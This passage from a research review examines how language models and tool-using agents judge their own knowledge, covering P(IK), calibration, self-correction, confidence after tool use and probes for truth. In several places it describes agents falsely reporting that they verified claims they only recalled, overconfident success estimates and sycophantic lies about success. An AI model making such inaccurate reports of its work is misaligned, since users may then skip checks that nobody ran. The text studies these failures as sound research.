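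Whether people retrieve an answer or calculate it depends on incentives as well as on the feeling of knowing. Schunn and colleagues gave 50 points for a correct retrieval on time and 5 for a correct calculation. People who chose to calculate were right nearly nine times in ten, for an average of about 4.5 points, so retrieval had the higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above about 9%. People chose retrieval on only 34% to 39% of trials, and were then right about two-thirds of the time. They evidently wanted to be much surer than they needed to be to maximize their points. Someone who had the same feelings but was willing to retrieve with less certainty would have calculated less often, so a failure to check doesn't necessarily mean that a person felt sure.

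People may also misdescribe how they decided. Carnegie Mellon University's *Cognitive Illusions and Misinformation Effect*, a page on Reder's research, describes experiments in which people quickly switched between recalling and reasoning as the success rate of each changed. They didn't notice the switching and assumed they had always searched their memory first.

### Access to an answer and the history of a check

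In the arithmetic experiments, the feeling of knowing predicted well whether people could quickly produce the right answer. Schunn and colleagues found gammas of 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for sharp, far above those for general-knowledge questions. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people had learned the arithmetic answers during the experiment, from a screen that always showed the correct one, so an answer that came to mind was usually right.

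None of these experiments varied whether people had verified what they knew, so none directly tests whether the feeling is stronger for checked facts. There is reason to doubt that it tracks checking, because experiences that could not have shown an answer to be false can strengthen it. People felt that they knew more after rating a word for pleasantness, or after seeing a problem that disappeared before they could solve it.

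People who have forgotten where they learned a fact may feel equally sure of it whether they looked it up or picked it up from a film. Someone who checked the same fact at school may no longer feel that they know it, because they have forgotten the answer. Remembering having looked something up may strengthen the feeling, but the feeling can be just as strong without that memory.

If a language model has a comparable feeling, it could mislead an agent in the same way. A question about `load_all` would seem very familiar to an agent that had read the name in fifty messages, even if nobody had opened the source code.

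## Confidence and the feeling of knowing in language models

Researchers can test for something like a feeling of knowing in a language model by asking whether it can answer a question, then having it answer and comparing its prediction with the result. The prediction works as a confidence rating whether or not the model feels anything. These ratings are often fairly accurate, but they estimate only whether an answer is right, and an agent can be confident and right about something it never checked.

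### Two measures from 2022

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two measures that later studies still use. To get one of them, P(True), the researchers sampled an answer from a model, showed it back to the model as a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "true". P(True) tended to be near 50% when the prompt contained no examples, but became reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included 20.

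P(IK), short for "probability that I know", applies to the question rather than any particular answer, so it is closer to a feeling of knowing. The researchers had to train models to produce it. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, calculated the share that were right, and fine-tuned the model to predict that share through an extra output. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two-thirds.

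On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated for the largest model (52 billion parameters) and separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. On other kinds of task, the AUROC ranged from 0.61 for completing a story to 0.93 for arithmetic, and calibration was often poor, usually because P(IK) was too low.

P(IK) also changed with the text in front of the model. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised this to 78%. In a separate test with math problems, hints taken from a different problem lowered P(IK), while misleading hints partly fooled the model. P(IK) thus estimates whether the model will answer correctly with the information it has, whether that comes from its weights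 or a document.

This estimate probably reflects, in part, how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of equal size on different text. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other model got right. The second model's average was also higher, by a similar amount, on the questions that only it got right. So P(IK) contains a little information specific to the model.

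Later work changed both the models and the tests. Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text, whereas current assistants go through further training that can distort their confidence. Newer studies can usually ask the model to rate its own confidence, without training a special output. They also test whether the ratings hold up when the model learns new facts, whether the model acts on them, and how tool use affects them.

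### Calibration without any checking

The 2022 trivia experiments show that calibration does not depend on checking. The models answered bare questions from their weights, without tools, so they had checked none of their answers. The largest model's P(IK) was still very well calibrated.

This is possible because calibration depends only on how often the model is right, not on what it did before it answered. Suppose an agent makes 200 claims, all with 95% confidence:

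| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 claims it checked | 99 | 1 |
| 100 claims it did not check | 91 | 9 |

Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in each of 200 claims, and the claims it hasn't checked are nine times as likely to be wrong as the ones it has. If it is right about 190 of the 200, it is perfectly calibrated. An agent can therefore be calibrated even when its confidence doesn't reflect which claims it has checked.

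An agent that took account of checking could give 99% to the first group and 91% to the second. It would still be calibrated, and its confidence would now rank right claims above wrong ones more often. But a user couldn't tell from these numbers what the agent had checked, because checking could be one of many things that affect its confidence. The same agent might give 99% to the unchecked claim that Paris is the capital of France, and 91% to a claim about `load_all` that it had checked with a patchy test suite.

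### When a model learns new facts

If a model's confidence followed its knowledge closely, teaching it new facts should update both. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, found that it usually doesn't. They asked models whether they could answer a question correctly and turned the reply into a score:

$$J = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

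If a model puts 60% on "yes" and 20% on "no", $J$ is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on question-and-answer pairs and compared how well $J$ predicted correct answers before and after. They then trained the fine-tuned models on the yes-or-no judgment itself.

| Model | Accuracy before and after new facts | AUROC of $J$ before | After new facts | After judgment training too |
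|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

All seven models became more accurate, but in six of them $J$ became a worse guide to which answers were right. In the seventh, Qwen2.5-14B, $J$ was about as good a guide as before. Most of the drops were small, but in Qwen2.5-3B $J$ went from useful to almost no better than guessing.

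The judgment can get worse even when the model keeps its other knowledge. In a larger experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, this training raised accuracy from 68% to 87% on the questions the model had been taught but lowered it from 67% to 55% on other trivia questions, and the model now judged almost every question answerable. Fu and colleagues then tried a gentler method, which corrects only the wrong part of an answer the model has written. Accuracy on other questions held steady at 68%, but the AUROC of $J$ still fell from 0.69 to 0.60.

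The researchers also tested where in the network the judgment forms. They garbled the subject of a question inside the model, which disrupted its yes-or-no answer, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see which layer recovered the answer. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier research using this method had placed the recall of facts about one-third of the way through. Fu and colleagues conclude that the judgment is a separate step that follows recall. This is plausible and fits their finding that judgment training mostly changes late layers while fact training changes earlier ones. But a model might prepare any yes-or-no answer late in the network, so the depth alone doesn't show that this step inspects the model's knowledge.

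In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out solutions to math problems, and the researchers asked it at successive points whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew, $J$ moved toward 0 or 1 and its AUROC rose. The AUROC here measures how well $J$ predicts the model's own final "yes" or "no", not whether the solution is right. The result shows that the model becomes more certain as it writes, but it would look the same if the model were becoming more certain of a wrong solution.

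### Acting on confidence

Models are trained on a great deal of human writing about doubt and certainty, so they can produce a plausible confidence rating without drawing on any internal signal. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests behavior instead, as in research on animals, which can't describe their doubts but can skip a trial when they are unsure. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees a record of 50 questions that it and a teammate have answered, with feedback on the teammate's answers. It then gets new questions and either answers each one itself or passes it to the teammate. The goal is to maximize the team's correct answers, so the model should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to get wrong.

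Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions and could see whether it kept the ones it had answered correctly. A model could also do well by passing on questions that looked hard, so Ackerman adjusted for signs of difficulty such as topic, question length and, for the science questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, Ackerman also adjusted for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

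After these adjustments, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before. The effect was weak, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. The correlation between earlier success and the choice to answer was at most 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in choices that the adjustments leave unexplained.

A low figure could mean that a model doesn't use its confidence or that its confidence is a poor guide. Ackerman therefore also compared the choices with how widely each model had spread its probability over the answer options in the earlier test, a rough stand-in for internal confidence. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. So some models seem to use an internal signal, though only in part, and the signal is only moderately informative.

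Several models also tended not to delegate, even to a teammate that had answered every question correctly. The models' choices, like those of the people in the arithmetic experiments, depend on more than confidence.

In a summary for the ICLR conference in 2026, Ackerman adds that the game can't fully rule out that a model is relying on knowledge of its own abilities that developers trained into it. A model could have learned that it is bad at chemistry and delegate chemistry questions without assessing the particular question. Researchers also disagree more widely. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), cites some studies that find models monitoring themselves and others that find their confidence judgments far from effective. It also notes that researchers use "metacognition" to mean quite different things.

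### Noticing an error and fixing it

Confidence could also prompt a model to reconsider its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They then showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and had it answer again.

In the middle step, which the researchers call verification, the model rereads its answer and judges it using the same weights that produced it, without consulting any outside source. This catches some errors, since the model endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Since 75.5% of first answers were correct, an endorsed answer was right about 82% of the time. When an agent says it "double-checked" on this basis, its answer is slightly more likely to be right than before the check, but a user would probably think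 it had looked something up.

Among wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted fairly well which ones it would reject and which it would endorse, with an AUROC of 0.74. The probability the model had assigned to the words of the answer predicted this no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The model's stated confidence evidently reflects more than how readily it produced the answer.

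But confidence did not predict whether the second attempt would succeed. When the model changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, and stated confidence separated successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.52. This makes sense, because doubt about an answer indicates a problem with it, but not whether the model knows the right one. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. For an agent with a search tool, low confidence is probably a better reason to search than to try again from memory.

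The model's activations contained somewhat more information than its words did. A probe on the line break right after the answer predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.61, and the same method reached 0.77 in Qwen2.5-7B. To test whether the activations there affect the model's behavior, Kumaran and colleagues garbled the answer inside the model, which nearly eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, and this recovered about 74% of the lost ability. Blanking out only the line break made no difference, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

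This is good causal evidence for an internal signal that evaluates answers and that the model's own reports only partly capture. The signal can't be tracking whether an answer was checked, because it varied from one answer to the next even though no outside check preceded any of them. It most likely tracks how well the answer seems to fit the question.

### Training for self-knowledge

Developers can train a model to judge its own knowledge better. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They scored how well the two responses matched using a version of $d'$ that compares how often the model says "yes" for questions it gets right and for questions it gets wrong.

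This score can differ sharply from simple agreement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave a "yes" or "no" that matched its performance on 91% of questions, the highest in the study. But it answered 93% of the questions correctly and said "yes" to nearly everything. Based on the published figures, it said "yes" to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. Its $d'$ was only 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

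To improve the score, Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with slightly different weights, tested each copy, and shifted the original toward the copies that did best. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matched whether the answer was correct. If only the match had earned a point, a model could have succeeded by answering everything wrong and claiming ignorance.

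All five open models in the main comparison improved. The $d'$ of Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.29 to 1.02, above all three commercial models. Before training, it said "yes" to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong; afterwards, these figures were about 71% and 31%. Its accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the gain in $d'$ may partly reflect better performance on the underlying task, as often happens with measures of this kind. Park and colleagues report that the benefit extends to other languages and to invented facts they had taught a model beforehand. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that self-judgment can recover if the training on judgment comes after the training on facts.

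Neither reward depends on how the model came to its answer. An agent trained this way would learn to say "yes" when it is likely to be right. Training would encourage it to represent whether it had checked a claim only to the extent that checking affected its chance of being right, and would not encourage it to distinguish a checked claim from an equally reliable memory.

### Confidence after a search or a code run

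An agent's confidence might respond sensibly to checking, rising after a test that could have failed but not after an irrelevant one. Or it might rise after any tool call. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the average confidence of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in three conditions: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use it. The comparison covered questions that the model got wrong in all three.

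| Tool and questions | No tool | Told to use the tool | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code runner, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code runner, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code runner, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

The model became more confident in answers that were still wrong when it used search, but less confident when it used a code runner. Xuan and colleagues suggest that code can visibly fail, while a search nearly always returns something. They also think that an agent treats searching itself as due diligence, whatever the search finds. They did not test this idea, but such behavior would closely resemble the false claims of verification in agents' reports.

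The comparison has a serious confound, because the search questions are about facts and the code questions are about mathematics. The model may have lost confidence in its mathematics for reasons unrelated to the kind of tool. Its score on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49% when it was merely told to use the code runner, so it was presumably seeing many error messages. Even after training, it was nearly 90% confident in its wrong answers.

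Other studies vary the text a model reads instead of the tool. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a passage containing the right answer, with or without two further passages. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence and made it a worse guide to which answers were right. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer barely changed confidence, although they gave the models reason for doubt. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) used questions the models could already answer and found that misleading passages inflated confidence even when only one passage in three was wrong.

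Irrelevant text doesn't always have this effect. *URAG* (2026) added ten random documents to the ten that a search had returned, and most of the methods tested became less certain and less accurate on two of three datasets. Irrelevant hints also lowered P(IK) in a 2022 study. In all these studies, someone other than the model supplied the text, so they don't show what an agent does after it decides to search.

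Models overestimated how often coding agents succeed in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which collected estimates of success before, during and after 100 difficult programming tasks. Each estimate came from a separate instance of the model that did the work, which could read the code but not run it. After the work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, while the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%.

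However, confidence sometimes fell as the agents did more work. Gemini's average estimate was 99% before the work began and lower afterwards. Claude's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. This growing doubt was almost useless because it was about as strong on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Estimates made before the work were, if anything, slightly better at picking out the successes than those made after seeing the finished code, though the differences could be due to chance.

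Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to hunt for bugs. In one task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being right because it matched the surrounding code, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%. This reviewer had actually checked the fix, just by reading the code. It followed the new field through the program and found that another function would drop the field from the output.

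On average, though, the instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, which could happen if the model had become less confident overall without learning anything about the particular code. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, but with 100 tasks even these differences are uncertain.

In these results, confidence seems to respond to how much plausible material the model has seen and whether anything visibly went wrong. Both are imperfect signs that a result bears on the claim. The results count against the idea that confidence rises only after an informative check, but they don't support a rise after every tool use either. A cleaner experiment would keep the claim and the words "all tests passed" the same and vary only whether the tests ever call `load_all`.

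Training can bring a tool-using agent's confidence closer to its accuracy, but depending on the reward, it can also make the agent less accurate. Xuan and colleagues tried a reward that gave a point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared gap between confidence and correctness. On Natural Questions, the average gap between the small search agent's confidence and its accuracy fell from 53 percentage points to 9, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. With no confidence, a wrong answer earned the same reward as a right one, so the agent lost little by giving a wrong answer with low confidence. A revised reward, which always scored a right answer higher than a wrong one, kept accuracy at 46% but left a gap of 30 percentage points.

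### When high confidence makes checking unnecessary

One could reasonably argue that users want correct claims, and that checking is only a means to that end. If an agent is 95% sure and its confidence is calibrated, it may not matter whether it checked. For example, users don't need an agent to look up the capital of France before it says Paris.

For many claims this is right, and a simple calculation shows which. Suppose a check would certainly reveal an error. It is then worth making if

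$$(1 - p) \times L > k$$

where $p$ is the calibrated confidence, $L$ is the cost of acting on a false claim, and $k$ is the cost of the check. If a check takes two minutes and the agent is 95% sure, the check pays off only when an error would cost more than 40 minutes. A wrong remark in a brainstorming session costs less than that, but a broken production release can cost far more.

Errors accumulate over a long task, even when each one does little harm. If an agent relies on 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An agent that skips every check because each claim seems safe enough will therefore usually rely on at least one false claim.

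The reply also assumes that the agent's calibration holds for the claim in question, but calibration is an average over many claims. An agent might be right 99% of the time about libraries it saw in training and 59% of the time about newer ones. If nine in ten of its claims concern the older libraries, it is right 95% of the time overall. It can then say "95%" every time and be calibrated, even though its answers about newer libraries are right only 59% of the time. The poor calibration of P(IK) on new tasks, and the damage that new facts did to $J$, suggest that such gaps are common where a model's situation has changed. The coding agents were far from calibrated even on average.

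Finally, a user may need to know whether an agent checked a claim, as well as how confident it is. Suppose two agents built on the same model both report being 95% sure that `load_all` is gone. If each searched the source code separately, the second report is further evidence. If both recalled it from the same weights, the second report adds almost nothing, because if one agent is wrong, the other probably is too. The stated confidence is the same in both cases, so the user needs some other way to find out what the agents did. If an agent writes "I verified this" when it only remembered it, the user may skip a test that nobody else has run.

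## Probes for truth and for strength of evidence

A probe reads a model's activations instead of its words, so it might detect information missing from the model's stated confidence. Researchers have used probes to look for truth more than for any other property, and their results show how much a probe's score can depend on the test sentences.

### From template sentences to a model's own answers

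In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They built most of the statements from templates, turning a true statement such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 1" into a false one by swapping in a random value, such as 34. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on a sixth. With activations from the middle of Llama 2 7B, it was right 83% of the time, compared with at most 56% when they prompted the model directly. The same year, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a linear probe could also separate true statements from false ones across several topics and sentence forms.

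Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the original probe's 83% accuracy and then made the test more realistic. When they chose false statements that were about as plausible to the model as the true ones, the probe's accuracy fell to 74%. They then asked the model trivia questions ten times each and kept the questions it answered correctly about half the time. Even a probe trained on the model's answers to these questions reached only 59% accuracy for Llama 2 and 58% for a second model.

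The researchers kept these questions because the model evidently knew something about them. But this selection excluded questions the model always got right or always got wrong, which are probably easier for a probe, so the 59% may understate how well a probe would do on ordinary answers. The result is still discouraging, because an agent most needs to check the answers it gives inconsistently.

Some probes fail because they read the wrong layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". Probes from the fourth layer of Llama-3.1-8B onward were almost perfect on similar sentences. On negated sentences, though, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. A probe that only detected whether a city and a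 country match would do this, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although the two don't match. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, but probes were much less reliable when judging a statement required several steps of counting or arithmetic.

A probe may also learn shortcuts such as the length of an answer. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* by adding the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and training the probe to detect whether the added word was right. Each answer appears equally often with each word, so its length alone can't predict the label. After training on one set of trivia questions, these probes reached AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.74 on two other sets. On those sets, they beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, but the ordinary probes did better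 on the original questions in two of the three models.

This design doesn't remove the shortcut entirely. The probes were non-linear, so if short answers are usually correct, they can learn that "True" after a short answer is probably right. The better results on new questions are therefore stronger evidence than the design, but the two kinds of probe read different tokens, which might explain some of the difference in their results.

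*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on five types of truth transferred well between those types in Llama-3.3-70B but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. An agent's false report of success could easily be such a lie. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end, or the reverse. This happened to information that the conversation was about, while representations of general knowledge mostly stayed the same. A truth probe that works on single sentences could therefore be misleading late in an agent's long task.

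### When the probe and the answer disagree

When asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model may give "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe on its activations gives that answer only a 10% chance of being correct. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct answers in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and found that such disagreements were rarely best explained by the model knowing the truth and saying something else.

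In many disagreements, the model was confident and wrong while the probe's prediction was uncertain. In others, the probe and the model were accurate on different questions, so averaging their predictions was often more accurate than using either alone. Disagreements where both were confident and the probe was right were common in only one of the three datasets, and the probe also made many errors there.

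The probes also had an unfair advantage because they had learned from many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. Similarly, a probe trained to detect whether an agent has checked a claim might contradict an agent that wrote "I verified this" because the probe is unsure, or because it learned something from its training examples that the agent never uses. The disagreement would not by itself show that the agent had overridden an internal signal that it had not checked.

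Activations may also add little to what the prompt and output already show. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations to signals from the output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness over features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise. It offers a good reason why correctness is harder to read from activations than refusal. A model decides whether to refuse, so its activations must contain that decision, but correctness depends on whether the output matches the world, which the model need not represent.

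Checking seems to fall between truth and refusal. An agent's past actions are usually in its context, so the model has the information it would need to represent checking, which it often lacks for truth. But nothing forces the model to form a separate representation of checking, the way deciding to refuse forces it to form one of refusal.

Researchers sometimes use the language of checking for a score that estimates truth. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) defines a score called P(Verified), which estimates the chance that a claim is factually correct. Based on a model's activations, the score might be 0.98 for "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris". The method uses no search or outside documents, so a claim can get a high P(Verified) without anyone having checked it. The method may well be useful, since scores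 based on activations generally beat those based on output probabilities.

### A third answer besides true and false

A probe with two answers has to label every statement true or false, even one the model knows nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes it unsuitable. A middling score could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor. The labels also reflect what is true in the world rather than what the model knows. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never learned about Bissau has no grounds for treating it as false. Finally, most probes read only the last token, which may not carry information from earlier in the sentence.

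Their alternative, sAwMIL, gives a probability for each of "true", "false" and "neither". For a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", it works as follows:

1. Collect the activations at every token and label the sentence as a whole. Train a linear classifier to find the tokens that best separate true sentences from all others.
2. Mark the highest-scoring tokens as carrying the signal, but only in the part that settles the claim, here "Latvia". Mark all other tokens as not carrying it.
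3. Train a second linear classifier on the individual tokens with these new labels.
4. Repeat the procedure for "false" and for "neither", then turn the three adjusted scores into probabilities.

The last step uses the formula

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}} + e^{z_{\text{neither}}}}$$

where $z_k$ is the adjusted score for label $k$. Scores of 2, 0 and -1 would give 84% for "true", 11% for "false" and 4% for "neither". A further procedure, conformal prediction, uses separate examples to decide which labels to keep, so that the kept labels include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. If it keeps both "true" and "neither", the probe is unsure.

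Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when conformal prediction allowed them to abstain. The three-way probe separated true, false and "neither" statements, and transferred better to new subjects. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" are not simply opposites, which suggests that a model can represent a claim as unsupported without representing its negation as supported.

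The researchers also pushed activations along the "true" direction just before the word that makes a statement true or false. This affected the probability of the correct word differently from that of a random word of the same length, and the effect was almost three times as large as with the kind of probe Marks and Tegmark used. The researchers did not test the "neither" direction this way, so there is no comparable evidence that models use it.

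### Whether "neither" could mean "not established"

The probe learned the "neither" label only from invented names. That leaves out most of the claims an agent would need to cover if it used the label to warn users that nobody has established a claim.

| Claim | Treatment under the probe's labels | Has the agent established it? |
|---|---|---|
| An invented city lies in an invented country | Neither | No |
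| An obscure drug has a certain use, which is true but which the model never learned | True | No |
| An answer to a question that scientists have not settled | Not included | No |
| Version 3 dropped `load_all`, which is true but which the agent only recalled | True, by the same rule | No |
| A function written this morning returns a list, as the agent found by running it | Not included, but the name is as unfamiliar as an invented one | Yes |

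The last two rows pose the biggest problem for using the probe on agents, because it could well pass a familiar claim that the agent never checked and flag an unfamiliar one that the agent did check. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for what a model doesn't know, and that researchers still need to test whether models represent real unknowns the same way.

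*Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that familiarity matters. The researchers used the same 16 models and added statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". They first trained a probe to separate true statements from all others. Then they retrained it with the invented statements counted as true, and measured what share of the real truths it no longer classified as true. This share was as high as 32.7%, but it was much lower when they counted the fictional statements as true instead.

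These losses show that invented statements lie close to true ones in the model's activations, while familiar fiction lies further away. They don't show a change in what the model believes, because retraining changes only the probe. A second test comes closer to showing such a change. The researchers put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked the model about true statements, and it stopped accepting up to 36.3% of those it had accepted before. Fiction again had a weaker effect.

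Both tests varied how familiar the added statements were, but not how familiar the judged truths were, so the results don't show that models are steadier about familiar facts. They do suggest that "neither" covers two quite different kinds of statement, those about unknown names and those the model recognizes as fiction. An agent working in a new codebase meets unknown names all the time, often in claims it can check and confirm.

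### How strong the evidence is

Medical researchers grade claims by how well studies support them, and such a grade seems closer to verification than truth is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether models represent these grades. He collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources. Of these, 20,611 had a grade of high, moderate, low or very low, converted from three grading systems. He trained a linear probe for each of 22 open models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) on the activations at the end of each claim, and separately asked each model for the grade.

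The probes had a median AUROC of 0.72. They predicted the correct grade for 47% of the test claims, while the models' answers were correct for 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. These results suggest that the models contain information about the strength of evidence that their answers do not reflect.

The gap in accuracy exaggerates the probes' advantage. Nearly half of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 49%, slightly more than the typical probe. The probes could learn from their training examples that "low" was common, but the models had no such guidance. A fairer comparison is how well each ranked the claims. The probes' rankings had a median correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, while the models' answers had almost no correlation with them.

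The models' question was also nearly impossible to answer from the claims alone. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of clinical trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's estimated risk of bias compared with the other trials'. A sentence reporting a trial's result doesn't usually show how carefully the trial was run, so an expert who saw only the sentence might do badly too.

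The probes probably relied on wording. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached an AUROC of 0.79, and adding activations to it helped in none of the 22 models. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probes on two grading systems and tested them on the third, their median AUROC fell to 0.52. In the six models tested, pushing activations along the direction for evidence strength changed the models' stated certainty no more than pushing them in a random direction. The probe could still help a reader find weakly supported claims, but a program that reads only the text would do about as well.

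Strength of evidence is different from truth. The collection includes 395 medical practices that doctors once considered well supported but that a trial later overturned. It is less clear whether models represent the two separately. In a subset where evidence grade and truth were unrelated, the direction for grade predicted truth no better than chance. But claims with low and high grades there came mostly from different sources, so the direction may have reflected each claim's source instead of its grade.

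A grade also describes the research behind a claim, not what the model did before repeating it. A model can state a conclusion supported by several large trials without having opened a report of any of them. It can also read the report of one small, poorly run trial carefully, and the evidence will still be weak.

### "Know" and "believe"

*Belief in the Machine*, by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, introduces KaBLE, a benchmark that tests how models handle the language of knowledge and belief. It places each of 1,000 sentences, half of them true, in 13 kinds of question. One kind has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

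Models often fail to acknowledge that a user believes X when X is false. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a summary of the published results for 24 models, reports that newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. The same models were right about 91% of the time when asked directly whether a statement was true. When the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X", false beliefs lowered their accuracy by only 1.6%.

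The results for "know" are harder to interpret. Models confirmed true statements more often after "I know that X" (92.1%) than when asked about X alone (85.7%). People can only know what is true, so "yes" is a reasonable answer. But the benchmark gives no right answer for this question when X is false, so a model that answered yes to every prompt containing "know" would get a perfect score on it.

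More recent tests suggest that models can recognize a false belief but often answer a different question from the one asked. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) asked ten open models the belief question using 18 expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

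In their written reasoning, the models often considered whether X was true. When they did, they answered 25% of the questions about false claims correctly, compared with 76% when they did not. To test whether this caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false claims rose from 48% to 81%. Telling the models to fact-check lowered it to 37%.

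These questions concern what a user believes, and none of the 18 expressions is "I checked" or "I verified". But the same confusion could affect an agent's reports about its own work. An agent asked whether it verified that `load_all` is gone might instead consider whether `load_all` is gone, and say yes because it remembers that it is.

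## Probes in tool-using agents and a direct test for a checking signal

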